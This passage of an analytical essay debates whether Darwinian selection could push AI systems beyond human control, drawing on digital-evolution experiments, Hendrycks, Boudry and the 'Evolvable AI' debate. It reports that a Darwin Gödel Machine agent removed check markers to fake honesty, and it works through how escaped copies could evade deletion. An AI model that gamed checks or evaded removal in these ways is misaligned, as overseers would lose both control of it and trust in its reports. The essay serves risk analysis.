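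Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. Tierra's programs used short patterns to mark places in their own code. A single mutation could turn the pattern for the start of the copying routine into the pattern for the end of the program. A program with this mutation calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring had only the first 45 and lacked the copying routine. But programs in Tierra could run one another's code, though they couldn't overwrite it, so these parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine.

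Programs resistant to these parasites then spread, followed by parasites that could get around the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite instead. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. None of these programs could represent a neighbour or plan to exploit one.

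Ray designed Tierra to favour evolution. He considered ordinary machine code "brittle", meaning that almost any random change makes a program useless, so he invented a language in which altered programs were more likely to work. Tierra is therefore a poor guide to how often random errors would produce useful variants in ordinary software. But most variation in software comes from deliberate edits, so this limitation matters less for Landry and Ellen's argument.

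Ray also had to write the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without one, using 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes in a minimal language called BFF. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran the combined code, which could overwrite itself, and split the result into two programs again. It gave no rewards. In about 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutations.

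Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also saw self-copying programs arise from random code and take over in other languages, but not in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction. None appeared there even after billions of steps, although self-copying programs they wrote by hand spread quickly and often took over. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that programs this long are too rare to arise by chance.

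Researchers who ran experiments in 2024 concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Later work has weakened that conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected self-copying programs only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the 2024 researchers, tested programs in BFF individually. On average, BFF produced its first self-copying program after they had tested about 5 million programs. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing them so that about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copying program, though no such program could take over without it.

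For premise 3, the takeover matters more than the origin. The first self-copying program can arise by accident, but it becomes common because of what it does to the programs it meets. Success at copying can also conflict with useful work. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave 32-byte programs polynomials to calculate. A program that calculated correctly was more likely to interact with others, and so had more chances to copy itself. The earliest self-copying programs used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the population solved fewer polynomials despite the reward for solving them. A later type that needed only a few bytes to copy itself then took over, and the number of solved polynomials recovered and then grew.

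That recovery counts against the expectation that selection will keep eroding useful functions. The compact programs tolerated mutations better and would eventually have taken over even without the polynomials, but the reward made this happen much faster. Still, when Cicala and colleagues built reliable copying into the system, the programs solved more of the harder problems than when they had to copy themselves.

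All these programs also depended on surroundings they did nothing to maintain. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the BFF experiments use a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out each instruction. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026), a theoretical preprint, reports that no virtual system has yet met the full requirements of life, which it lists as self-production, agency and open-ended adaptation.

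### Co-option

In co-option, a new variant reuses a function that already exists. Tierra's parasites co-opted their neighbours' copying routine. Cicala and colleagues found another case when they penalised long calculations during a test, which favoured programs that stopped early. The system put each program's test input, usually a number above zero, in one of the processor's storage slots. It set that slot to zero when programs interacted. In a minority of runs, programs appeared that stopped early only if the slot was not zero. The slot's value, which was there for another purpose, let them stop early in the test and still copy themselves afterwards.

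Ellen thinks co-option could make selection fast. Early life had to evolve every ability from scratch, whereas AI systems already contain many working functions that a small change could redirect. This is one reason he thinks the process would take centuries rather than billions of years. Co-option also partly explains where new traits come from, since a useful variant could consist mostly of old parts with a new connection between them.

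Ellen argues that a tiny piece of code can redirect a system far more capable than itself. His analogy is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. When a rat swallows the parasite, the parasite reaches the rat's brain, and the rat loses its fear of the smell of cat urine. A cat is then more likely to eat the rat, which brings the parasite to its next host. Ellen adds that the parasite infects about 30 percent of people and that infected people have more accidents.

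The human part of the analogy is weak. The change in the rat's behaviour helps the parasite because cats eat rats. Cats hardly ever eat people, so even if the parasite makes people more accident-prone, this doesn't help it reproduce. Code that redirected an AI would likewise have to cause behaviour that led to more copies of that code, which most malfunctions don't do.

The parasite also had a very long time to adapt to rats, whose brains have changed slowly. An AI system's code may change every few months, and a variant that exploited one version might fail on the next. But a company may run millions of copies of the same model, and a variant that worked on one could work on all of them. An AI or its engineers can also compare its code with a clean copy, which a rat cannot do with its brain. How much that would help depends on premise 5.

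Ellen identifies a different flaw, which is that a variant that co-opted an AI's functions, unlike a parasite, might help the rest of the machinery to last and spread. There would then be no reason to remove it. He argues that, in evolutionary terms, the parasites are the people who restrict the machinery for their own benefit, and he compares their safeguards to a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria. He expects selection to remove such safeguards because they reduce how much the machinery reproduces. That follows only if machinery without safeguards leaves more copies, and it will leave fewer as long as people buy the machines and insist on the safeguards.

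## Whether people, markets or the open environment do the selecting

Whether machinery without safeguards leaves more copies depends on who or what decides which machinery to copy. Premise 4 is that no person or planner decides this. That is true of the bacteria in a hospital but not of pedigree dogs, because breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Today's AI looks more like dog breeding, because companies choose which models to train, release and retire. But competition between the companies might leave them little real choice.

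### Competition and selfish traits

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that natural selection will act on AI agents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that these agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: they will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will base new agents on old ones, and some agents will spread more than others. Since natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

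Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He compares two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so embedded in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive and influence later designs.

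Hendrycks also imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling theirs not to get caught. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught has more options, so he expects it to do better and other companies to copy it. But whether it does better depends on the penalties. Suppose breaking the law earns $10,000 and carries a 5 percent chance of a fine. If the fine is $100,000, breaking the law gains $5,000 on average. If the fine is $300,000, breaking the law loses $5,000 on average, and companies have a reason to copy the law-abiding agent.

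Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. He predicts that competition will also lead companies to give up oversight, because checking an agent's work looks like a waste of money after months without a mistake. He also expects people to have less influence over later generations once AI systems design their successors. He thinks only unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition, though he also proposes regulation and ways of building better motives into agents.

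The history supports the claim that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance. It is weaker evidence of selection for selfishness, because Hendrycks uses the word broadly enough to cover an AI that takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement, also applies it to AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. The power loom would count as selfish by that standard because it spread at the expense of weavers, though it stayed under its owners' control. The argument still has to show that selection for traits that help a product sell also favors traits that help it escape control.

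### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich reject that step. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. The conditions don't specify who decides which dogs breed.

They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space to show how much else the conditions leave open. Each dimension of this space is a way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately members copy themselves. Another is whether specialised cells do the reproducing, as eggs and sperm do in animals. A population is also closer to the textbook case if small changes tend to make small differences to success, and if success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves without varying.

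AI development differs greatly from textbook natural selection. Developers borrow freely from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design instead of adjusting it. According to Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is foresight. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it, and they can choose which results to keep. Choosing matters more than predicting. Plant breeders who bombard seeds with radiation get random mutations, but they still decide which plants to grow again.

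Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models are much more domesticated. OpenAI decided what to build and release as GPT-5, which did not emerge from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that both count as selection, but the difference greatly affects the result. Aggression often helps animals in the wild, whereas people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of establishing natural selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then drawing conclusions that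 hold only for blind selection.

They add that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating people into copying them by making the dog cute. That description explains nothing new, because breeders' preferences already account for the floppy ears. The same objection applies to some descriptions of machinery's implicit needs. If data centres buy a chip because it is fast, saying that selection has served the chip's need for clean power also explains nothing new.

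Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting, and keep full control of its reproduction. Breeders also make mistakes when they don't understand the mechanism, and some new potato varieties have turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich accept that modern AI is similarly opaque. They think this makes accidents more likely but doesn't make selection blind, because people still choose among the results.

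A clever AI might pretend to be docile so that people keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already be selfish, so this scenario cannot explain how selfishness arose. Evolution could explain it only if each of many generations became slightly more selfish and developers never responded effectively. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary explanation, but a selfish motive that arose some other way could still spread.

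They concede that truly unsupervised reproduction would be dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves without permission and competed for computing time and money, they could "go feral", like domestic animals that start breeding on their own. If the copies varied, selection over many generations would favour self-preservation and resistance to being switched off. People might even set this up deliberately. In Robotic Park, an imaginary project described by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, people build a factory inside a huge wall but don't choose which robots reproduce. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners get to print more robots.

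Even AI that escaped human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich expect a highly intelligent system to plan its own improvements instead of relying on trial and error. Premise 4 would then be false because a planner would be doing the selecting, but the planner's criteria could still be bad for people.

### Whether a market is a breeder

Hendrycks relies on competition between companies, so his disagreement with Boudry and Friederich depends largely on what markets select for. They point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and airlines that have accidents lose customers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, contrary to early predictions that competition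 would erode its standards.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate. A nuclear plant can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, while general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has anticipated. Aviation is also an unusually favourable case because a crash endangers the customers themselves. Customers have much less reason to avoid a product if its dangers are hidden from them or fall mainly on other people.

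A product can also come to dominate a market without any customer preferring it. Suppose firms use one of two bookkeeping agents, which start with equal market shares. One keeps its records in a standard format. The other uses a format that only it can read, which makes it harder for customers to leave. Each year 20 percent of the standard agent's customers reconsider, compared with 5 percent of the other's, and those who reconsider pick either agent with equal probability. The agent that is harder to leave has 72 percent of the market after ten years and eventually settles at 80 percent. If the firms that reconsider instead pick each agent in proportion to its current market share, the agent that is harder to leave reaches 99 percent in about 30 years.

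This is an example of Hendrycks's system that is inconvenient to switch off, and the trait can spread without planning. But a regulator could stop the spread fairly easily by requiring all bookkeeping agents to use the standard format, as regulators have required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers. The advantage would disappear once customers left both agents at the same rate. Someone would have to notice the overall result, though, because no individual customer was responsible for it.

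Something similar happened with a real model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Its manner had kept it in use longer, whether or not anything in the model aimed at that. OpenAI still controlled the selection, however, and retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

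A farmer who keeps his best animals and eats the rest gradually changes the breed, even if he only wants good animals next year. Charles Darwin called this unconscious selection, which falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Unconscious selection seems the best description of a market with human customers, who choose each purchase but usually don't choose the overall direction of change. Premise 4 is therefore partly true of markets, but what spreads still depends on what people will pay for.

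That dependence could weaken without any AI escaping. Suppose an AI that runs a mine buys pumps from an AI-run factory, which buys its steel from an AI-run mill. Each system chooses its suppliers to keep its own business going, and people affect the result only as owners, regulators and customers at the end of the chain. If most trade were between such businesses, the market would be much closer to the environment that Landry and Ellen describe. However, a planner would still be involved in each purchase, and the planners could have good criteria.

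### From breeding to an ecosystem

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think breeding could turn into blind selection sooner than Boudry and Friederich suppose. In the abstract of their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, survival in an open environment determines which systems reproduce, and human control erodes.

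Breeding of this sort is already common. Developers generate variants of prompts or models, test them, and keep the best. Systems such as Ray's Tierra are closer to an ecosystem, since Ray did not choose which programs would spread, but they ran inside sealed simulations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are most concerned about AI that becomes able to evolve greater complexity in the open. They think this threshold may matter more than human-level intelligence. One of their examples is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release about their paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots that evolve could need only animal-level intelligence to do serious harm, especially if many of them cooperated.

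A breeder can lose control by selecting for traits that help an organism escape. Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for large ears, which don't help with escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that developers have made chess computers more capable for decades without making them harder to control. However, chess skill is useless for copying software to another server, which requires programming skill. AISI's replication tests measure abilities of this kind. The chess example does support Boudry's narrower point that a system can become more capable without becoming inclined to escape, so selection for programming skill could produce AI that is able to copy itself but doesn't.

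Control also weakens when many people share it. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company might select for docility, then a social media platform for engagement and a criminal for evading filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers, each with different preferences, produced the medieval varieties of crops. He considers a criminal who breeds harmful AI a human adversary, and thinks breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type of AI.

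This dispute is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences. A farmer who regretted a new variety could stop planting it, but his neighbours could carry on. Similarly, someone who publishes a modified model controls the first copy but cannot recall the rest. A person may make each copy, yet no one can control the reproduction of the whole population. That makes a harmful variety harder to stop, although it does not mean the variety is serving its own needs.

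AI could also find ways to reproduce that its breeder did not supply. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by acquiring genes that other bacteria evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the suggestion that a language model could do something similar by predicting which functions it needs in order to replicate and survive, then incorporating code that provides them. The variation would then come from planning, and survival in the environment could determine which versions spread.

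Finally, an attempt at control can select for systems that evade it. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this will happen unless the control is completely effective. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself every ten days on average, and people find and delete each copy after an average of five days. Each copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors, so the escaped agent's lineage produces about one more copy before dying out. Suppose also that one in 1,000 new copies is a variant that takes people an average of 12 days to find. This variant leaves 1.2 successors on average. If copying and deletion happen at random times, it has about a one-in-six chance of establishing a lasting population. About one escape in 6,000 would therefore produce such a population, and selection within it would favour variants that were even harder to find.

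Good but incomplete control could still be enough. If people found the variant in nine days, it would leave 0.9 successors and die out too. Health authorities eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because they reduced the average number of new infections per case to below one. Antibiotic resistance is a more worrying comparison if escapes are frequent or new variants differ greatly from old ones, since a single change might then evade the controls.

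Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through an accident or malice, but doubts that this would end in catastrophe. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without either side winning permanently. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies out with them, so that comparison would fail for machinery that no longer needed people.

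A reader of his essay added that feral animals keep many traits from domestication. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier to people than wolves are. Escaped AI might likewise stay docile for some time, depending on how much docility hindered its survival and reproduction, and on how many generations had passed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is approaching an ecosystem scenario. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) drops the proof requirement and relies on tests.

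The system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. It keeps an archive of agents and, in each round, selects some as parents. Each parent modifies a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming problems. Agents that still work join the archive, and the system discards the others. The archive can preserve designs that seem mediocre at first but later lead to better ones. The developers reported that the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

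This process clearly involves variation, heredity and selection, and an AI writes the variations. Boudry nevertheless classes it as breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. The archive and the selection of parents also follow rules that the agents cannot modify, so an agent would have to score better on those tests to have more offspring.

However, it might score better without doing what the breeders wanted. In a separate experiment, the developers tried to produce agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used a tool. Their check relied on special markers in the agent's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the developers had told it to leave alone, and it kept making false claims. Avida's programs got past Ofria's test in much the same way.

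The developers controlled reproduction throughout, but they selected for high scores rather than honesty. They noticed the problem because they had kept records of each agent's code and ancestry. If they had missed it, a flaw in the test could have made the agent an ancestor of many others, spreading a trait that nobody chose even though people had set the criterion. Premise 4 can therefore be partly true even in a laboratory, to the extent that breeders' tests differ from what breeders want.

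Later systems give more of the process to AI. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents by clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants. This is closer to biological fitness than a single test score is, but people still choose what the descendants have to be good at. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. That gives AI more control over variation, but the further step that matters for premise 4 would be control over which agents to copy.

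### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to the *Proceedings*, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to blind evolution. Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July, and Boudry answered it in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more complex, people breeding it will have to judge it by its visible behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still, at 95 percent confidence, have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that could be 300 failures daily. Boudry accepts that judging by behaviour is risky but considers it normal, since breeders improved dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

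Farming also provides an example against his view. Some barnyard grass in rice fields has come to look so much like young rice that farmers overlook it when they weed. The farmers did the selecting and got the opposite of what they wanted. But the grass reproduced without farmers choosing to breed it. Its resemblance to rice also directly helped it survive, which most hidden faults in a model would not do. A fault that harms people once in 10,000 uses may be very dangerous, but selection will spread it only if it leads to more copies or comes with something else that does.

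Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether the deception arose from evolution or training. AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with inherited variation. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the way human writing suggests. He argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring because of the trick, even without understanding it, whereas a language model gains nothing comparable because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

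That seems too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, and the company trains the next version on their ratings, flattery affects what the company copies. As Hendrycks observes, a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. The incentive is much weaker than a moth's, because the company can notice the flattery and train against it.

Boudry supports his position with an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Training keeps changes to a model's parameters if they improve its score on a task, whether or not the model would resist deletion. Drexler also notes that developers increasingly build compound systems, which may start dozens of specialised models for brief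 tasks and then shut them down, so there is no single, lasting unit whose survival is at stake.

This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training gives a model an instinct for survival. It is less effective against Ellen, who expects selection to act on components, whether or not the whole system is a unified agent. Architectures and training procedures are close to what he means by components, and they can spread for hardware-related reasons. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas sometimes win because they suit the available chips, not because they are better. Neural networks, for example, became much more successful once researchers could run them on graphics processors. Manufacturers have since designed chips specifically for neural networks, so the software and the hardware have each created conditions that suit the other.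 People made all of these choices because they wanted better AI, so the case shows that a substrate can influence human selection, but not that it can replace human selection.

Drexler's description is also limited to how developers make a model. After training, companies and users select whole systems when they decide which to deploy, modify or retire. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents were also selected as whole systems, since bankruptcy removed an entire agent, though all of them ran on the same unchanged model.

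Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying they cite in current models did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry maintains that all AI so far has been under human control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which one of Boudry's readers took as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI was collapsing. However, going feral would require both acting outside set limits and producing copies that people could not shut down and that passed on their differences to further copies.

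Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI would cause trouble.

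They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to environmental damage. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues would regulate it with the worst outcomes in mind. Boudry replies that caution can also kill. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, and several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle limited to catastrophic and irreversible risks, but questions whether technical experts on AI understand what it takes for a system to have goals.

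Precaution is a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but it does not make premise 4 more likely to be true. The two sides are closer on policy than their debate suggests, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction. That control would be much harder to achieve once model weights are public.

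### Thresholds for evolvability

The breeder and ecosystem scenarios are of limited use to a regulator who cannot tell which one an AI system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would check a system for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself autonomously.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
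- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
- Some variants do better than others because of rewards, test scores, popularity, survival or evasion.
- It can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A safety test before release would not cover what the agent later became. They would therefore require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, tools and models each version came from. Developers could not release an agent able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would also need a way to revoke each variant, and would have to show in advance that shutdown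 worked under unfamiliar conditions.

The proposal covers the whole arrangement around a model, where selection would happen. But the five properties alone would not distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. A company's software might automatically start more agents when demand rises, let them keep notes, and retain the versions with the best results. This arrangement could have all five properties even if an employee could still stop every copy. The proposed thresholds are also rules for developers, and none specifies a quantity to measure. One possible measure is the average number of successors a copy produces without human approval before people remove it. If this stayed below one for every variant, unsupervised copying would die out, as in the example of the escaped agent.

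Rana and Singh have AI agents in mind, but their questions also apply to simpler machinery. The hypothetical data centre has the first four properties without any intelligent agent. A lineage record would show the new cooling module's share growing relative to the old one's long before it reached half the machines. Someone could then check whether the machines running it were rejecting heavy jobs, and decide whether the robots should keep copying it.

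## Whether error correction and planning could outpace selection

A lineage record might show that a new cooling module is taking over a data centre, but someone has to read the record and act on it in time. Premise 5 is that no amount of monitoring and correction can cancel the effects of selection. Ellen and several readers of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* consider this premise the main crux. Its critics think something could remove harmful variants faster than they spread.

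### Redundancy and checksums

The critics' best evidence is that computers can copy data almost perfectly, even with unreliable parts. Suppose a storage device gets one bit in a million wrong. A system that stores three copies can compare them bit by bit and keep whichever value at least two copies agree on. If p is the chance that any one copy of a bit is wrong, and errors in different copies are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

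3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. A 100-gigabyte file contains 800 billion bits, so a single copy would have about 800,000 wrong bits, and the majority version of three copies would have two or three. With five copies the chance falls to about 10p³, which is about 300,000 times lower, and only one such file in 125,000 would contain any error.

Voting helps only if each copy is right more often than not. If each copy of a bit were wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of three would be wrong about 65 percent of the time. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Anders Sandberg, who has worked with Landry on the limits of control, opens with a clip that applies the same reasoning to AI systems: once they are reliable enough, combining several could make the whole far more reliable than any one of them.

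A checksum, a short number calculated from all the bits in a file, is a more efficient way to find errors. The sender calculates it before copying and the receiver recalculates it afterwards. If the two numbers differ, the receiver requests another copy. A random error has about one chance in 4 billion of going undetected with a 32-bit checksum, and a negligible chance with a 256-bit cryptographic one.

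One commenter on Ellen's post proposed using such methods to protect an entire AI. Many copies would check one another's software and switch off any copy that had become corrupted. The commenter expected this to prevent corruption until the heat death of the universe. That estimate seems about right for random copying errors, since each extra copy makes an undetected error much less likely and requires only some extra storage.

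But somebody installed the new cooling module, so it didn't begin as a copying error. The robots then copied it accurately from machine to machine, and a checksum would have confirmed that every copy was faithful. Heredity requires accurate copying, so this kind of error correction would help the module spread. To stop it, the robots would have to compare each machine with a master copy of the old software, and they would then have to reject every improvement too.

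### Errors that are hard to define

Ellen accepts that engineers can reliably correct errors at the level of bits, and that backups work well in aeronautics, where the code is not constantly changing. He doubts that the same methods extend to a large neural network, let alone an automated economy, where the code keeps learning and the hardware differs slightly from one build to the next.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996, is an example of what he is worried about. Its main and backup navigation computers ran the same software, which engineers had reused from the slower Ariane 4. Both failed when a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The software had been copied correctly, so comparing more copies would not have revealed the flaw.

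At the level of bits, an error is any difference from the original. In a program, it is a difference from what the designers specified, and the specification may itself be wrong. An automated economy has no original and no complete specification, so a checker would need another way to decide which changes are harmful. Landry and Ellen give three main reasons to think no checker could do this well enough.

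Ellen argues that a more capable AI needs more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of components. A system of 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs and about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of any size. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the pairs and squares the number of combinations. He adds that monitoring the side effects of one piece of code takes several more pieces, which have side effects of their own, so adding code to monitor the system would leave even more side effects unmonitored.

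The arithmetic is correct, but it counts possible interactions, and most of them have no effect worth monitoring. Engineers also design systems to keep interactions few, for example by letting two programs communicate only through a fixed set of messages. A check can also be simpler than the system it checks. One thermometer can show that a room with thousands of machines is overheating, whichever combination of them is responsible. But it won't detect a pump leaking vapour, so simple checks like this work only for harms that somebody has thought of measuring.

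Inspecting new code takes time, and its effects may spread before the inspection ends. A variant that grows by 10% each cycle would go from one machine to about three after ten cycles and 117 after fifty. The AI could inspect new code before running it. Ellen objects that the AI cannot pause all its code, because the inspecting program is part of the AI. It could pause only the new code, but he doubts it could be sure the rest had not changed, since stray physical effects can alter what is in memory.

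That last worry is about bits, and Ellen has already accepted that correction works for them. His better objection to pausing is that an inspector often cannot tell what new code will do without running it among the things it will interact with. Software companies deal with this by first releasing an update to a small share of their machines and watching what happens. This limits the damage from most faults, but it would miss an effect that appeared only when the update was running nearly everywhere, or only after twenty years.

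A controller's model of the world has to be simpler than the world, so it leaves things out. Petillo explains why this might matter by comparing a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. Molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple law can predict the pressure. With three orbiting bodies, small errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially until the prediction is useless. He asks whether an AI's effects on the world would be more like the gas or the three bodies.

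Even if they resembled the orbiting bodies, control might still be possible, because a controller can keep measuring. Suppose an error of one millimetre in an object's position doubles every day. After 20 days, a prediction would be off by about a kilometre. If the controller measured the position to the nearest millimetre every day and pushed the object back on course, the object would never be off by more than a few millimetres. Frequent correction can replace long-range prediction, but only if the controller measures the right thing and detects changes while it can still reverse them.

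### The Boeing door

In the discussion of Petillo's summary, a defender of the argument illustrates the problem of relevance with the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier fatal crashes to learn from. The defender imagines one worker distracted by a text message while fitting the bolts, and another who skips an inspection after a quarrel at home. No model of aircraft safety includes the quarrel. On this view, adding a second layer of control to monitor the first would not help, because somebody would still have to decide what the second layer should check.

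The accident shows that small errors can combine to get past several safeguards, but the response to it supports the critics. Regulators grounded aircraft with the same type of panel, airlines found loose bolts on some of those planes, and mechanics tightened the bolts. Checking the bolts was enough, so neither Boeing nor the regulator needed to know about anyone's quarrel.

Another reader argued that people already run very complicated systems with very low failure rates, by spending money on backups and staying well within their limits. In this reader's view, errors in these systems get cancelled instead of building up, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. One reply was that an AI shaping the whole world would have far more to manage than an airline. The defender who raised the Boeing case replied that engineers normally reduce the number of unknown factors as they learn,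 whereas an AI that keeps learning and changing would keep creating new ones.

Imperfect control makes eventual failure certain only if the risk does not fall quickly enough. Suppose the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 1 percent per century. The total risk is then about 5 percent after 500 years and 63 percent after 10,000, and it keeps rising toward certainty. If the chance instead starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the total never reaches 2 percent. The defender asserts that the number of unknown factors could never be assumed to decrease, but gives no measurement or derivation to support this.

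### What the impossibility results prove

Landry and others support premise 5 with theorems, and the theorems themselves are mostly sound. Landry discusses Rice's theorem most. On The Jim Rutt Show, he illustrated it with the example of receiving a message from an alien civilisation and wanting to know, before reading it, whether reading it would be safe. He said that no algorithm could determine this for an arbitrary message.

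To see why the theorem holds, suppose a program called Check could tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever open a certain valve. Someone could then write a program that runs Check on its own code, opens the valve if Check predicts that it never will, and leaves the valve shut otherwise. Check is wrong about this program, so it cannot be right about every program.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the correct answer for all programs, but it allows one that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including many safe ones. Programmers have used similar methods to prove that some software, including a small operating system called seL4, meets its specifications. The AI could also write only programs that are easy to check, though it would have to give up some useful ones. A proof about code is little help in predicting the code's effects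 in a mine.

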